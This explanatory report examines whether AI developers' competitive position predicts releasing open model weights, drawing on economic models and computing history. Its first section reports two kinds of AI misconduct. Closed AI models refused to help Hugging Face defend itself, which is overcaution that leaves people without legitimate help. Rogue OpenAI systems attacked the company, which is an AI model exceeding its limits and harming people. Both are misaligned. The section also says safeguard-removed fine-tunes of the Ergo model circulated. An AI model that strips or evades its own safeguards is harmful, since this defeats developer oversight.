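# Predicting when AI developers release model weights from their competitive position

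## What does releasing weights mean, and who counts as a challenger?

Some AI developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access over the internet, while others put them online for anyone to download. Economists who study technology markets have long argued that companies give technology away when they are trying to catch up and keep it to themselves when they are ahead. If that holds for AI, it could help forecast which abilities will become freely downloadable and when, including abilities that criminals or hostile states would want. Testing it requires defining what counts as a release and who counts as a challenger.

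### What a download allows

A language model's weights are the numbers it uses to calculate an output from an input, such as a question. The developer sets them during training by running the model on many examples and adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence says and whether or not the developer also publishes the training data. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through the developer's app or its programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) makes the same distinction, because many of the risks people attribute to open models begin when the developer gives up exclusive control over use.

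The user of a closed model sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. The developer can monitor those requests, refuse some of them, close an account or change the model at any time. Once the weights are public, according to a 2024 report by the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, people can run the model on their own or rented machines without sharing any data with the developer, which matters to hospitals and banks. They can also fine-tune the model, which means retraining it on new material, with far less money and skill than training one from scratch would take. When Amazon (2026) released the weights of its programming model Ergo on 1 December 2026, it said customers had asked to run the model on their own hardware and fine-tune it on their own data.

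Fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse certain requests. One day after Ergo's release, the German site KIberblick reported in *Amazon Ergo* (2026) that versions with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, although the licence forbids it. Users of closed models also get around refusals, through cleverly worded prompts or the fine-tuning that some APIs offer, but the developer can notice this and respond. The developer usually can't do so once a model has been downloaded. Some people who want fewer refusals mean no harm. According to the industry analysts at RedMonk, in *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, Hugging Face asked leading closed models for help when rogue OpenAI systems attacked it in 2026. The models refused, so the company defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from China.

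Nobody can recall model weights once they have been released. Hugging Face can delete its copy, but the NTIA notes that people who have already downloaded the weights can still share them by other routes. In 2023, the French company Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central copy to take down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that deleting the main copies stops many casual users, though not determined ones. Releasing weights also makes flaws harder to fix. The host of a closed model can correct a dangerous flaw for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

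A permanent release is not necessarily easy to use, however. The smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes and needs data-centre equipment: at least four of Nvidia's GB300 processors or eight of its B200s. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes more generally between a model being available and people actually having access to it. The NTIA expects takedown requests to have more effect on very large models than on small ones that fit on a private machine, because very large models tend to run in commercial data centres.

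### From API access to open source

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. For forecasting releases, four sets of terms cover most of what developers now do.

| Terms | What outsiders may do | Example in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| API access only | Send requests to a model they cannot download | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |
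| Restricted licence | Download, run and alter the model, within limits on use or on the size of the business | Ergo (Amazon) |
| Permissive licence | Use, alter, sell and pass on the model, provided they keep the licence notice | Gemma 4 (Google) |
| Full open source | All of the above, and study or repeat the training with the published data and code | Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) |

Restricted licences vary a good deal. Ergo's allows free commercial use, but a firm that hosts the model as a service for others needs a separate contract with Amazon once its revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. According to KIberblick, this counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, so a conglomerate with a small hosting business would quickly reach the threshold. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build the Olmo models, lists similar thresholds for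 Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and for Meta's Muse Spark Open. The licence for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, is unusual in requiring a security review for companies above $10 billion.

Many people call all of these models "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, asks for detailed information about the training data. For *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied it.

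It is uncertain how far the licences bind anyone. Lambert notes that courts have tested few of the conditions, and RedMonk adds that the law has not settled whether copyright applies to weights. A large company with a legal department will probably comply anyway, but someone planning a cyberattack has little reason to. Moving from API access to downloadable weights therefore affects the spread of dangerous abilities much more than changing the licence does, though the licence can greatly affect a developer's income.

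### Three meanings of position

The challenger hypothesis is that developers publish their weights when they trail the leader and keep them closed when they lead. A developer that takes the lead should therefore stop publishing.

A trailing company supposedly releases weights because it gains users by giving away something it could not have sold for much, while a leader would be giving away its main product. Calling a company trailing or leading requires a scale, and at least three are in use.

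One measure of competitive position is capability rank, which compares a developer's best model with the frontier, the highest capability that any publicly known model has reached. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, and Ergo had 323, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 177 days before. Such rankings omit unreleased models, so the true distance may be greater.

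Developers can also be ranked by share of sales, which can give a very different order from a count of users. Mozilla reported, when it launched the first edition of its study, that open models carry roughly a third of real-world AI use but earn only 4% of the revenue. In August 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek overtook Google as the company receiving the most requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. DeepSeek was an incumbent by traffic on that one service, but the 4% figure suggests that its share of customer spending on AI was much smaller.

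The remaining scale measures a developer's strength in a complement, which is a product that sells better when another product is cheap. Cloud computing is a complement of AI models because someone who downloads a free model still needs computers to run it.

Amazon's position varies widely across these scales. It is a challenger in capability. Peter DeSantis, the Amazon executive quoted in press coverage of the launch, concedes that Ergo does not match the best closed models. Amazon is the incumbent in cloud computing. Its cloud division, AWS, took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a little over a quarter of a market that *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) put at $168 billion. Its lead is shrinking, as AWS's share fell by three percentage points in a year, according to market figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).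 Amazon's share of model sales is harder to determine, because it also sells access to other companies' models, including Anthropic's. Ergo had no sales before its release, but Amazon sells the models that Ergo trails if everything customers run through its cloud is counted.

Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, points to Amazon's cloud business as the explanation for the release. Amazon can give the model away and still make money running it, which a company that sells only models cannot do. The licence is consistent with this explanation, since its revenue threshold affects rival hosting firms but not ordinary business users. But Moonshot and Meta use the same threshold without owning a cloud business like Amazon's, so the clause is weak evidence of motive. Amazon's cloud lead also doesn't explain the timing, because Amazon already led the market in 2025. At its annual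 cloud conference that year, RedMonk recalls, AWS's chief executive Matt Garman said of open-weight models: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Amazon released Ergo at the same conference a year later.

### Why position has to be measured first

With several scales to choose from, an analyst can make the hypothesis fit almost any decision. Amazon published Ergo's weights, so the analyst can say that Amazon trails in capability and is therefore a challenger. If Amazon had kept Ergo closed, the same analyst could have pointed to its cloud revenue and called it an incumbent. Because the explanation would have fit either decision, it didn't predict the one Amazon made. In the extreme case, an analyst calls every company that publishes its weights a challenger, which makes the hypothesis true by definition, so no release could count against it.

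Forecasters can avoid this problem by choosing the scale and recording each company's position on it before the company decides whether to release weights. Even "rank in capability" is too loose if the test is chosen afterwards. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Amazon published scores of 77.9% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 75.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 74.2% for Ergo and 71.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By that test Moonshot leads the field and still publishes its weights, which plainly contradicts the hypothesis. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work, Kimi scores 35.7% and Fable 70.2%, which makes Moonshot a challenger. Defenders and critics of the hypothesis would each be tempted to cite the test that supports their view. Choosing a broad index in advance prevents this, though the index may hide a real lead in one field.

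The gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on when it is measured. When Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind the first closed model to reach its score. By 3 December, Raschka put the gap at 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released.

A company's competitive position must also be measured independently of the release, because publishing weights can itself move the company up or down. Free weights let any hosting firm offer the model, often cheaply, which brings in users. DeepSeek's lead in OpenRouter requests may therefore be partly a result of its openness. Using those figures to classify DeepSeek, then testing whether its class predicts openness, would get the causation backwards. Traffic from before the announcement would be safer evidence, and revenue or benchmark rank from that time would be safer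 still, provided the company's earlier open releases had not already affected them.

### What a prediction has to name

A useful prediction about weight release names both the developer and the model, because a developer may treat its models differently. In 2026, Alibaba released a version of its Qwen 3.8-Max model with 27 billion parameters (roughly, weights) under a permissive licence, but released the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under terms that restrict commercial use. The prediction "Alibaba will stay open" would therefore have been right about the smaller version and wrong about the larger one. Google likewise publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models but keeps its flagship Gemini closed. Anyone worried about dangerous abilities needs a prediction about the developer's strongest model.

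A prediction that a developer will release weights has to name the licence terms, because these can change from one version to the next even when the weights stay downloadable. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence in June 2026, then added a security-review condition with GLM-5.3 in August. Google moved the other way, releasing the first three generations of Gemma under a custom licence and the fourth under a permissive one.

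A forecast also has to name a date by which the weights will be online, because an announcement doesn't guarantee that they will be released. RedMonk found that the publication delay, the time between a model's announcement and the posting of its weights, is typically 10 to 14 days for Chinese developers and often a hundred days or more for American ones, if they post the weights at all. The model can also change during the delay. Mistral trained its Large 4 model for three more weeks before posting the weights in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that this training raised its scores in programming and cyber defence. A forecast based on earlier tests would have underestimated what the released model could do.

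One prediction that meets these demands is that a developer more than three months behind the frontier on a chosen index will post the weights of its strongest language model, under terms that allow free commercial use, within 60 days of announcing it. Events can prove this prediction wrong, but it also has to be more accurate than guessing. Of the 96 models that RedMonk was tracking in September 2026, 51% were open in some form, so a forecaster who knew nothing about any company's position and always guessed "open" would have been right about half the time.

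## Why would challengers open and incumbents close?

When a company publishes its weights, other firms can sell access to its model, often for less than it charges. The company therefore needs something in return: extra sales of another product, customers who no longer fear a price rise, more users, or improvements that outsiders make. A market leader can want these as much as a company trying to catch up, but the leader usually has more model revenue to lose. Most of the case for the challenger hypothesis rests on that difference.

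### Making a complement cheap

A company sells more of its own product when the product's complements, the things people buy to go with it, are cheap. When flights to Miami get cheaper, for example, more people go there and need somewhere to sleep, so hotels can charge more. Joel Spolsky's *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002) used this example to explain why profit-seeking companies were paying for open-source software. Such companies gain by turning complements into commodities, goods that many competitors offer in almost identical form. IBM, for instance, was becoming a consulting business, and a firm that gets its software free may still pay consultants to make it work. Nvidia, which sells chips, and Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, have the same kind of reason to publish models.

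In this argument, the benefit of releasing a model doesn't depend on being behind. A dominant chipmaker gains more from free models than a small one does, because it will sell most of the extra chips. A company's rank in AI affects only what the release costs it, since a company that leads in models probably has model profits to protect.

Spolsky himself doubted that a free product always becomes a commodity, because switching to it can be a nuisance. He passed up a free browser he liked because one keyboard shortcut was different. A challenger's free model might therefore take fewer customers from the leader than the argument suggests. He also thought companies don't always plan their releases. He suspected that Netscape's managers had gone along with their programmers when the company opened its browser's code, and he thought Sun was damaging its own hardware business by promoting Java,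 which lets the same program run on anyone's machines. Identifying a complement after a release is therefore weak evidence that the company made the release to sell more of that complement.

### Promising not to raise prices

A business that builds its systems around someone else's model must pay to set them up, and the supplier can raise the price afterwards. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) analyses this problem for a monopolist with a new product. It shows that the monopolist can earn more by committing in advance to let competitors in later if customers' set-up costs are large, but can typically earn as much without the commitment if those costs are small.

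An invented example shows why the size of the set-up cost matters. Suppose a customer values a model at $100 a year for two years, must spend $150 at the start to adopt it, and buys from a supplier with no running costs. By the second year the customer has already spent the $150, so the supplier can charge the full $100. A customer who expects this will sign up only if the supplier pays them $50 in the first year, but a cash offer would attract people who take the money and never use the model. If competitors can sell the same model in the second year, its price falls to zero, and the customer will pay up to $50 in the first. If the set-up cost is only $60, the supplier doesn't need to promise to let competitors in. It can charge $40 in the first year and $100 in the second, for the same $140 total that it could charge in the first year if it let competitors in.

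Published weights make such a promise believable because the developer can't take them back. If it raises its prices, customers can run the same model with another host. But a restricted licence like Ergo's weakens the promise, because the large hosting firms customers would most likely turn to need the developer's agreement.

The company in Farrell and Gallini's model is a monopolist, so their argument gives a leader a reason to open. A challenger probably has more need to reassure customers, since they have other suppliers and may wonder whether it will survive. But this comparison goes beyond Farrell and Gallini's argument, and a leader could have the greater need if its customers have become nervous about depending on it.

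### Winning users

Some products, such as telephones, become more useful as more people use them. The effect can also be indirect, as when a popular computer attracts more software. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, asked which companies in such markets would want their products to work with their rivals' products.

In the model, a customer will pay r + v(y) for a product, where r is its basic value to that customer and v(y) is the extra value of belonging to a network of y users. Each additional user increases this extra value, but by less than the one before. The network includes only the company's own customers if products are incompatible, and every company's customers if they are compatible. Customers have to guess how large each network will be, and in equilibrium they guess correctly.

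When products are incompatible, people's expectations can decide which company wins. If people expect one company to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate. With full compatibility there is only one equilibrium, in which companies with equal costs have equal shares of the market. Katz and Shapiro conclude that companies with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society, while companies with small networks or weak reputations tend to favour it. If a leader with 90 million users links up with a challenger that has 10 million, the challenger's customers get a network ten times as large, while the leader's customers get one that is 11% larger and the leader loses its main advantage.

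This is close to the challenger hypothesis, but a developer can make its model compatible with a rival's without publishing the weights, by having its API accept the same requests. The result applies to publishing weights only if the release itself enlarges the network, for example by encouraging people to write tools that work with the whole family of models.

A free product may also fail to overtake a closed one. *Two-Sided Competition of Proprietary vs. Open Source Technology Platforms* (Economides and Katsamakas, 2006) compares industries built on a proprietary platform, such as Windows, with those built on an open-source one, such as Linux. The owner of a proprietary platform can charge users and application developers different prices, so it can charge one group little and earn the money back from the other. Economides and Katsamakas conclude that the proprietary system is likely to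 dominate, and suggest that this may explain Microsoft's position in PC operating systems. *Dynamic mixed duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) models competition over time between a profit-maximising company and a free product, based on Windows and Linux. The company can stay ahead if it starts with a larger user base.

In both analyses, one platform is open from the start, so they help explain why a leader can stay closed even when a rival is free, but not why a company would choose to open.

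### Opening part of a product

*How open is open enough?* (West, 2003) studies how Apple, IBM and Sun chose between open and proprietary technology. A company wants people to adopt its technology but also wants to keep the profits. According to West, companies prefer to stay proprietary whenever they can, but sometimes only one or two market leaders can. The others open up when their market share is too small to pay for their own research, when they can't resist customers who demand shared standards, when a rival standard is winning, or when they decide to make their money elsewhere.

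West found two kinds of compromise between open and closed. A company can open some parts of its product and keep the more profitable parts closed, much as Google publishes Gemma's weights and withholds Gemini's. It can also disclose the technology on terms that make it hard for competitors to use, as restricted model licences do. West observed that most users seemed to value technology less when it came with such terms, particularly when they had a more open alternative. If AI users do the same, a developer with a restricted licence gives up some control and gets little adoption in exchange.

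All three companies had succeeded with closed products before they opened anything, and West warned that his findings might not apply to new entrants, which many AI developers are. He also did not settle whether the pressure to open would remain limited to less successful companies or eventually reach all of them. Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne (2008), in *Opening Platforms*, expected proprietary and shared platforms to converge on a mixed form, in which one body controls the technology and several firms serve the users. That would leave a smaller difference between challengers and incumbents than the hypothesis requires. A Harvard working paper on software that mixes open and closed modules, summarised by Linux Today, found that companies may also become more closed in response to competitors.

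### Attracting outside developers

A company that opens its technology may also get ideas that its own staff would not have had. *Innovation, Openness, and Platform Control* (Parker and Van Alstyne, 2018) weighs this benefit against the loss of control. Outside developers can build on an open platform more easily, but the company has a harder time charging for access.

The equations are in an earlier draft, Parker and Van Alstyne (2013), *Innovation, Openness & Platform Control*. A company owns a platform worth V and gives outside developers free use of a part worth S, which it can then no longer sell. Developers turn this into applications worth p each. The number of applications is kS^α, where k measures how easily they can reuse the free material, and α lies between 0 and 1, so that each further dollar of free technology yields less than the one before. The company and the developers split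 the proceeds equally. Leaving out the second period, in which developers build on one another's work, the company earns

V − S + ½pkS^α

A company should keep giving technology away until the last dollar given away brings back exactly one dollar. The platform's value, V, doesn't affect where that point lies. If the best amount to give away is $100 million, a company with a $200 million platform should open half of it, and one with a $10 billion platform should open 1%. Parker and Van Alstyne therefore find that a more valuable platform should be less open. They also find that a company should open more when there are more outside developers, and less when those developers compete fiercely, because low prices leave less money to share.

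The free material in the analysis is made up of things like software libraries and programming interfaces. An AI developer can't usefully publish 1% of a model's weights, but it can publish a small model and keep the large one, so the result applies better to a company's whole range of products than to its decision about a flagship. V also measures a platform's value rather than its rank, so a company could lead a very small market and still have good reason to open.

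These arguments describe what a company should do to maximise its profit. With help from 14 outside experts, Parker and Van Alstyne rated 18 platforms and judged that nine had the right level of openness, six were too closed and three were too open. If companies choose the wrong level half the time, even a correct theory of their interests will often fail to predict what they do.

### A worked release decision

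A company should publish its weights if it would gain more profit from complements than it would lose on the model.

In a hypothetical example, a challenger and an incumbent each keep 60 cents of every dollar of model revenue as profit, and publishing their weights would destroy 70% of that profit. Publishing would therefore cost each company 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 cents per dollar of model revenue. The challenger has $200 million in model revenue, so it would lose $84 million. If free weights would bring it $300 million in extra profit from, say, cloud computing, it would come out $216 million ahead, so it opens. The incumbent has $10 billion in model revenue, so it would lose $4.2 billion. Even a gain of $1 billion, more than three times the challenger's, would leave it $3.2 billion worse off, so it stays closed.

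If the challenger's gain stays at $0.3 billion while its model revenue grows, it should close once that revenue passes 0.3 ÷ 0.42, or about $0.71 billion. The turning point moves a good deal with each assumption:

| Change to the example | Profit lost per dollar of model revenue | Revenue above which the company closes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 cents | $0.71 billion |
| Margin of 40% | 28 cents | $1.07 billion |
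| Margin of 80% | 56 cents | $0.54 billion |
| Opening destroys 35% of model profit | 21 cents | $1.43 billion |
| Opening destroys all model profit | 60 cents | $0.50 billion |
| Gain of $0.15 billion | 42 cents | $0.36 billion |
| Gain of $0.6 billion | 42 cents | $1.43 billion |

The most doubtful assumption is that the gain from complements stays fixed. A company with a more popular model may also sell more cloud computing when it gives that model away. If the gain rises by 20 cents for every extra dollar of model revenue, the turning point moves to about $1.18 billion. If it rises by 42 cents or more, the company has no reason to close, however large it grows. The challenger hypothesis therefore holds only if the gain from complements grows more slowly than the loss of model profit.

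The loss also depends on what competitors do. If rivals' free models would destroy 50% of the company's model profit even if it stayed closed, publishing its own weights costs it only the remaining 20 percentage points, or 12 cents per dollar of revenue, and it should stay open until its revenue reaches $2.5 billion. One release can therefore reduce the loss from the next. A company can also limit its loss by publishing a smaller model instead of its best one. If the $10 billion incumbent published a model that cost it only 5% of its model profit, it would lose $0.3 billion, which a modest gain elsewhere could cover.

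The example covers a single year, but the benefits may take longer. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face and model documentation to estimate what developers gain from openness. Short-term benefits covered less than half of the costs. They attribute the rest of the benefits to learning. Outside developers adapt a model, its owner sees what works, and the next version improves and attracts more users. In the worked example, a company with $1.5 billion in revenue would lose $630 million and gain $300 million, so it should still release its weights if it expects later improvements to be worth more than $330 million.

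Jamison and Yu inferred these future benefits rather than observing them directly. They chose the cost of openness to fit what companies had done, then worked out how large the future benefits would have to be to justify those choices. This assumes that the companies chose well. If a company opened too much by mistake, they would wrongly infer that it expected large future benefits.

### When an incumbent opens

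*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accounts for customers getting better at using a model the longer they use it, which the worked example leaves out. In the November 2026 version, an incumbent, meaning the company that entered the market first and was initially the only supplier, faces a new competitor. The incumbent's best level of openness depends on how much its customer has learned.

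In the first period, the incumbent decides how open to be and whether to charge a high or low fee per use of its model. Its customer is a company that adapts the model for an application, such as a coding assistant. To reach quality Q, the customer spends cQ²/(1 + η), where η is the incumbent's openness and c sets the general level of costs. More openness therefore makes quality cheaper for the customer. A better application gets more use, and the incumbent collects its fee for each use.

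In the second period, an entrant offers a similar model at the low fee, and the incumbent must match that price to have a chance of keeping the customer. Whatever the incumbent published in the first period now helps the entrant, because the customer can reuse some of the same tools and methods, which divides the cost of adapting the entrant's model by 1 + η. The customer's experience with the incumbent's model divides the cost of staying by 1 + kQ, where k measures how much the customer learns from each unit of first-period use, and use is assumed to equal quality. The customer stays if it has learned at least as much as the incumbent has given away (kQ ≥ η).

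The incumbent works out in advance what the customer will do, which leaves three strategies worth considering. Xu and colleagues call them Harvest, Defend and Dominate. In one of their illustrations the customer earns 5 per unit of use, the fee is 2.5 or 0.5, c is 1 and openness can go up to 1.5. Putting three values of k into their formulas gives these results:

| Learning (k) | Best strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | Customer in second period | Incumbent's total revenue |
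|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | Leaves | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | Stays | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Stays | 9.0 |

When the customer learns little, keeping it would cost the incumbent too much. The incumbent therefore opens completely to encourage use, charges the high fee while it can, and lets the customer leave. Once k passes about 0.19, the customer is worth keeping, so the incumbent restricts openness to make the entrant's model harder to adopt. Above about 0.24, the incumbent does better by cutting its fee, which increases use and learning enough that it can open up again without losing the customer.

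The company is the incumbent in every row of the table, yet its openness falls by more than three-quarters and then mostly recovers. No one could have predicted these changes from its incumbency alone. In the Harvest case it is fully open, which the challenger hypothesis rules out for a leader.

The contradiction is less direct than it looks, because Xu and colleagues mean more by openness than downloadable weights. Their scale combines access to weights with documentation, tools, stable interfaces and licence terms. A closed developer can therefore move up the scale by publishing better guides for adapting its model, without releasing its weights. Predicting weight releases from these results would require knowing the threshold on the scale at which developers release them. With a threshold of 1.4, only the Harvest incumbent in the table would do so, while with a threshold of 1.0 the Dominate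 incumbent would too.

Xu and colleagues also treat the competing models as about equally capable, so their incumbent enters the market before the entrant but doesn't have a better model. They therefore largely leave out the version of the hypothesis that concerns capability rank. They also assume that the developer still controls the price of its hosted service after opening, with Alibaba's Qwen models as their main example. But under a permissive licence, any cloud company could host the same weights and undercut a high fee, so harvest seems more plausible with a restricted licence.

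Even so, k matters for forecasting and may be measurable. Xu and colleagues suggest giving new tasks to teams with different amounts of experience with one model, then comparing how much that experience saves them on that model and on a rival's. They find that the incumbent has more trouble keeping its customer when experience carries over to the rival. That should make Harvest more attractive, so an incumbent whose customers can switch easily may have less reason to stay closed.

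### Better models and openness rules

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the challenger hypothesis. In it, a developer chooses how open to make a general model of a given quality, from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public, with no limits on use). A specialist firm then improves the model for a particular field, and the two firms share the revenue. More openness makes it cheaper for the specialist to improve the model and saves the developer money on hosting, but the developer cannot charge as much and has to rely more on benefits such as reputation.

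Without regulation, the developer generally prefers to close as its model improves, even when openness would do a lot for the developer's reputation. A good model earns enough from subscriptions and licences without the specialist's help. In the formulas, for a given level of openness and split of the revenue, the specialist improves a good model by the same amount as a poor one, but the developer gives up more revenue when the model is better. Qiu and colleagues compare this with actual releases, in which better models have had more closed components. Jamison and Yu also cite 2025 empirical work by Habibi, who found that the incentive to publish may weaken as a model approaches the frontier.

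Qiu and colleagues' result follows partly from their assumption that the cost of release, which covers work such as documentation and managing safety risks, grows with both openness and quality. This by itself makes openness less attractive for better models. The developer they model also has no competitors, so it closes because its model is good in absolute terms, whereas under the challenger hypothesis a developer closes because its model is better than others. As the whole field improves, a developer that stays a year behind the frontier will eventually close if openness depends on absolute quality, but will stay open if it depends on rank.

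Qiu and colleagues then add a regulator that penalises developers whose models fall below a minimum level of openness. The penalty represents legal duties that open models are exempt from, as some open models are under the EU's AI Act. A developer may respond by opening its model just enough to avoid the penalty. The AI model's initial quality determines whether raising the penalty or raising the minimum has more effect.

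A rule requiring full openness, which Xu and colleagues consider, can also change the price. In the last row of the table, the incumbent could no longer keep its customer under such a rule, so it would have no reason to offer the low fee. It would charge 2.5 instead of 0.5, and first-period use would fall from about 5.1 to 3.1 even though the model would be more open. The customer would gain in the second period because the entrant's model would be easier to adapt. Society as a whole loses from the rule only when customers learn enough from use, which in this illustration means that k exceeds a threshold slightly above 0.25.

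### Predictions to test

These arguments lead to several predictions about the weights of a developer's strongest model, and some of them conflict.

- Developers well behind the frontier, on an index chosen in advance, publish their strongest model more often than developers at or near it.
- A developer stops publishing its strongest model when its model revenue grows faster than its profit from complements, though it may go on releasing smaller ones.
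- Of two developers with the same rank and similar model revenue, the one that earns more from chips or cloud computing is more likely to publish.
- A developer becomes more likely to publish after a close competitor has released a model of similar quality, because it has less revenue left to protect.
- Market leaders whose customers can switch easily are more open than leaders whose customers would find it moderately hard. This would support Xu and colleagues against the simple hypothesis.
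- Developers that keep the same distance from the frontier go on publishing as their models improve. If they close anyway, absolute quality matters more than rank.

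## Did earlier computing companies behave this way?

Computing companies faced similar choices long before language models. They could publish a machine's technical specifications or a program's source code, the text programmers write and others need to change the program. In these cases, a company's position means its share of its product's market just before the decision.

### The IBM PC and the PS/2

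*The IBM PC, Part 1* (2026) reports that IBM had 40% of the world computer market in 1980 but offered almost nothing to people who wanted their own small computer. Its earlier single-user machine started at $9,000. An internal study found that parts bought through IBM's usual channels would cost more than a personal computer could sell for, so the chief executive, Frank Cary, let a small team in Florida ignore company practice. The team bought its processor from Intel, its disk drives from Tandon and its operating system from Microsoft.

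When the PC went on sale in August 1981, IBM published the specifications so that other companies could make software and accessories for it, but it didn't intend them to copy the machine. IBM also published the BIOS, the built-in program that starts the computer, but claimed copyright in it, which would let IBM sue anyone who copied it, according to the blog post *IBM PC introduced, August 12, 1981*. Competitors avoided infringing the copyright by writing their own programs to do the same job. They could buy nearly everything else, because IBM had left Microsoft free to sell the operating system to others. By March 1983 there were more than 20 clones. Compaq, one of the clone makers, had sales of $110 million in its first full year, according to Campbell-Kelly, Aspray and colleagues (2013) in *The Shaping of the Personal Computer*.

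IBM sold a million PCs in three years, but openness was only part of the reason. *The IBM PC, Part 2* (2026) argues that buyers were waiting for a standard, and that IBM's brand and marketing made its machine the most convincing candidate. A little-known newcomer might have published the same specifications and sold very few machines.

The clones soon took customers from IBM. Its share of the personal computer market fell from 41% in 1985 to 30% in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Alliance of 60 Firms Announces Plans to Develop New System* (1988). In April 1987 IBM replaced its PCs with a new range, the PS/2. The more expensive models had a patented bus (the part of a computer that carries data between components) called Micro Channel, and IBM charged other manufacturers to use it. *The PS/2*, a page of company history by IBM, acknowledges that Micro Channel was partly an attempt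 to thwart clones.

IBM was still the largest manufacturer when it closed its product, which fits the challenger hypothesis's prediction that leaders close. But the hypothesis also predicts that a company closes as its competitive position strengthens, and IBM's was weakening.

The plan at first looked as if it might work. *Introducing the First PS2 Clones* (New York Times, April 1988) reported that Dell and Tandy were willing to pay between 1% and 5% of their sales for the rights. But customers' existing add-on cards didn't fit Micro Channel machines. In September more than 60 companies backed a rival bus that would accept the old cards, and on the same day IBM announced a new machine that would take them too. By 1994 IBM had lost first place, according to *The IBM PC* (2012), a history column in *Communications of the ACM*. IBM could close its new design, but other companies kept improving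 the old one, which IBM couldn't withdraw.

### Netscape against Microsoft

Netscape's Navigator was the first web browser to reach a mass market. In the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, the court relied on estimates that Navigator's share of browser use fell from above 80% in January 1996 to 55% in November 1997, while the share of Microsoft's Internet Explorer rose from about 5% to 36%. In findings published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2006), the court attributed some of this shift to Microsoft improving its browser and giving it away for free, but most of it to Microsoft's use of its monopoly in PC operating systems. For example, Microsoft had stopped PC makers from removing the obvious ways of opening Internet Explorer.

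On 22 January 1998 Netscape made its browser free and promised to publish the source code of the next version. *Anyone remember this?* (Baker, 2008) reproduces the announcement, which explains the commercial reasoning. Sales of the browser on its own had fallen from about 45% of Netscape's revenue at the end of 1996 to 13% a year later. Netscape hoped that a free browser would bring customers to its website and its server software, whose code it did not release.

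Netscape's decision to release its browser code was less deliberate than the economic models assume, though it appears to fit their prediction that a company opens its software once it has little revenue left to lose. Hamerly, Paquin and Walton recall in *Freeing the Source* that managers debated for months whether to give the browser away, then decided within 24 hours to release the code.

Netscape's position is also hard to classify. It led among all browser users, but among people who started using a browser in the last six months of 1997, 57% used Internet Explorer and 39% used Navigator, which makes Netscape the challenger. Microsoft was more clearly a challenger, because it entered the browser market with almost no share. It never published its browser's code, and giving the browser away was enough for it to win.

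Netscape posted its code on 31 March 1998, and AOL bought the company the following year. *Epilog* (Raymond, 2000), by a programmer whose writing had influenced Netscape's decision to release the code, describes a slow start. For more than a year, outsiders needed a licence for another company's software to build the browser from the published code. Few outsiders joined, and the project took two and a half years to produce a browser fit for general use. Jamie Zawinski, one of its leaders, resigned in 1999. Chalmers reported Zawinski's view that open source works, but that sprinkling a dying project with "magic pixie dust" can't rescue it.

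Raymond nevertheless thought the release had achieved its original aim, which was to stop Microsoft from monopolising browsers. That was generous, since Internet Explorer still had more than 77% of the market in December 2007, according to ABC News' *AOL to End Support for Netscape Browser*. By then Netscape's own browser had 0.6%, while Firefox, which grew out of the published code, had just over 16% and was gaining. But AOL had handed the code to a separate foundation in 2003, along with $2 million, according to InternetNews' *Netscape Browser Finally Officially Dead*. The release was a partial success if judged by what happened to the technology, though Netscape's managers would probably have called it a failure.

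### IBM and Linux

Linux is a free operating system that volunteers and companies develop together. *IBM to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001* reported that IBM's chief executive, Lou Gerstner, promised in December 2000 to spend $1 billion on it the following year. The magazine Dataquest estimated that this was a fifth of IBM's research and development budget. IBM made Linux available on all its servers, adapted 2,800 programs from other companies and trained 300 consultants to design Linux systems.

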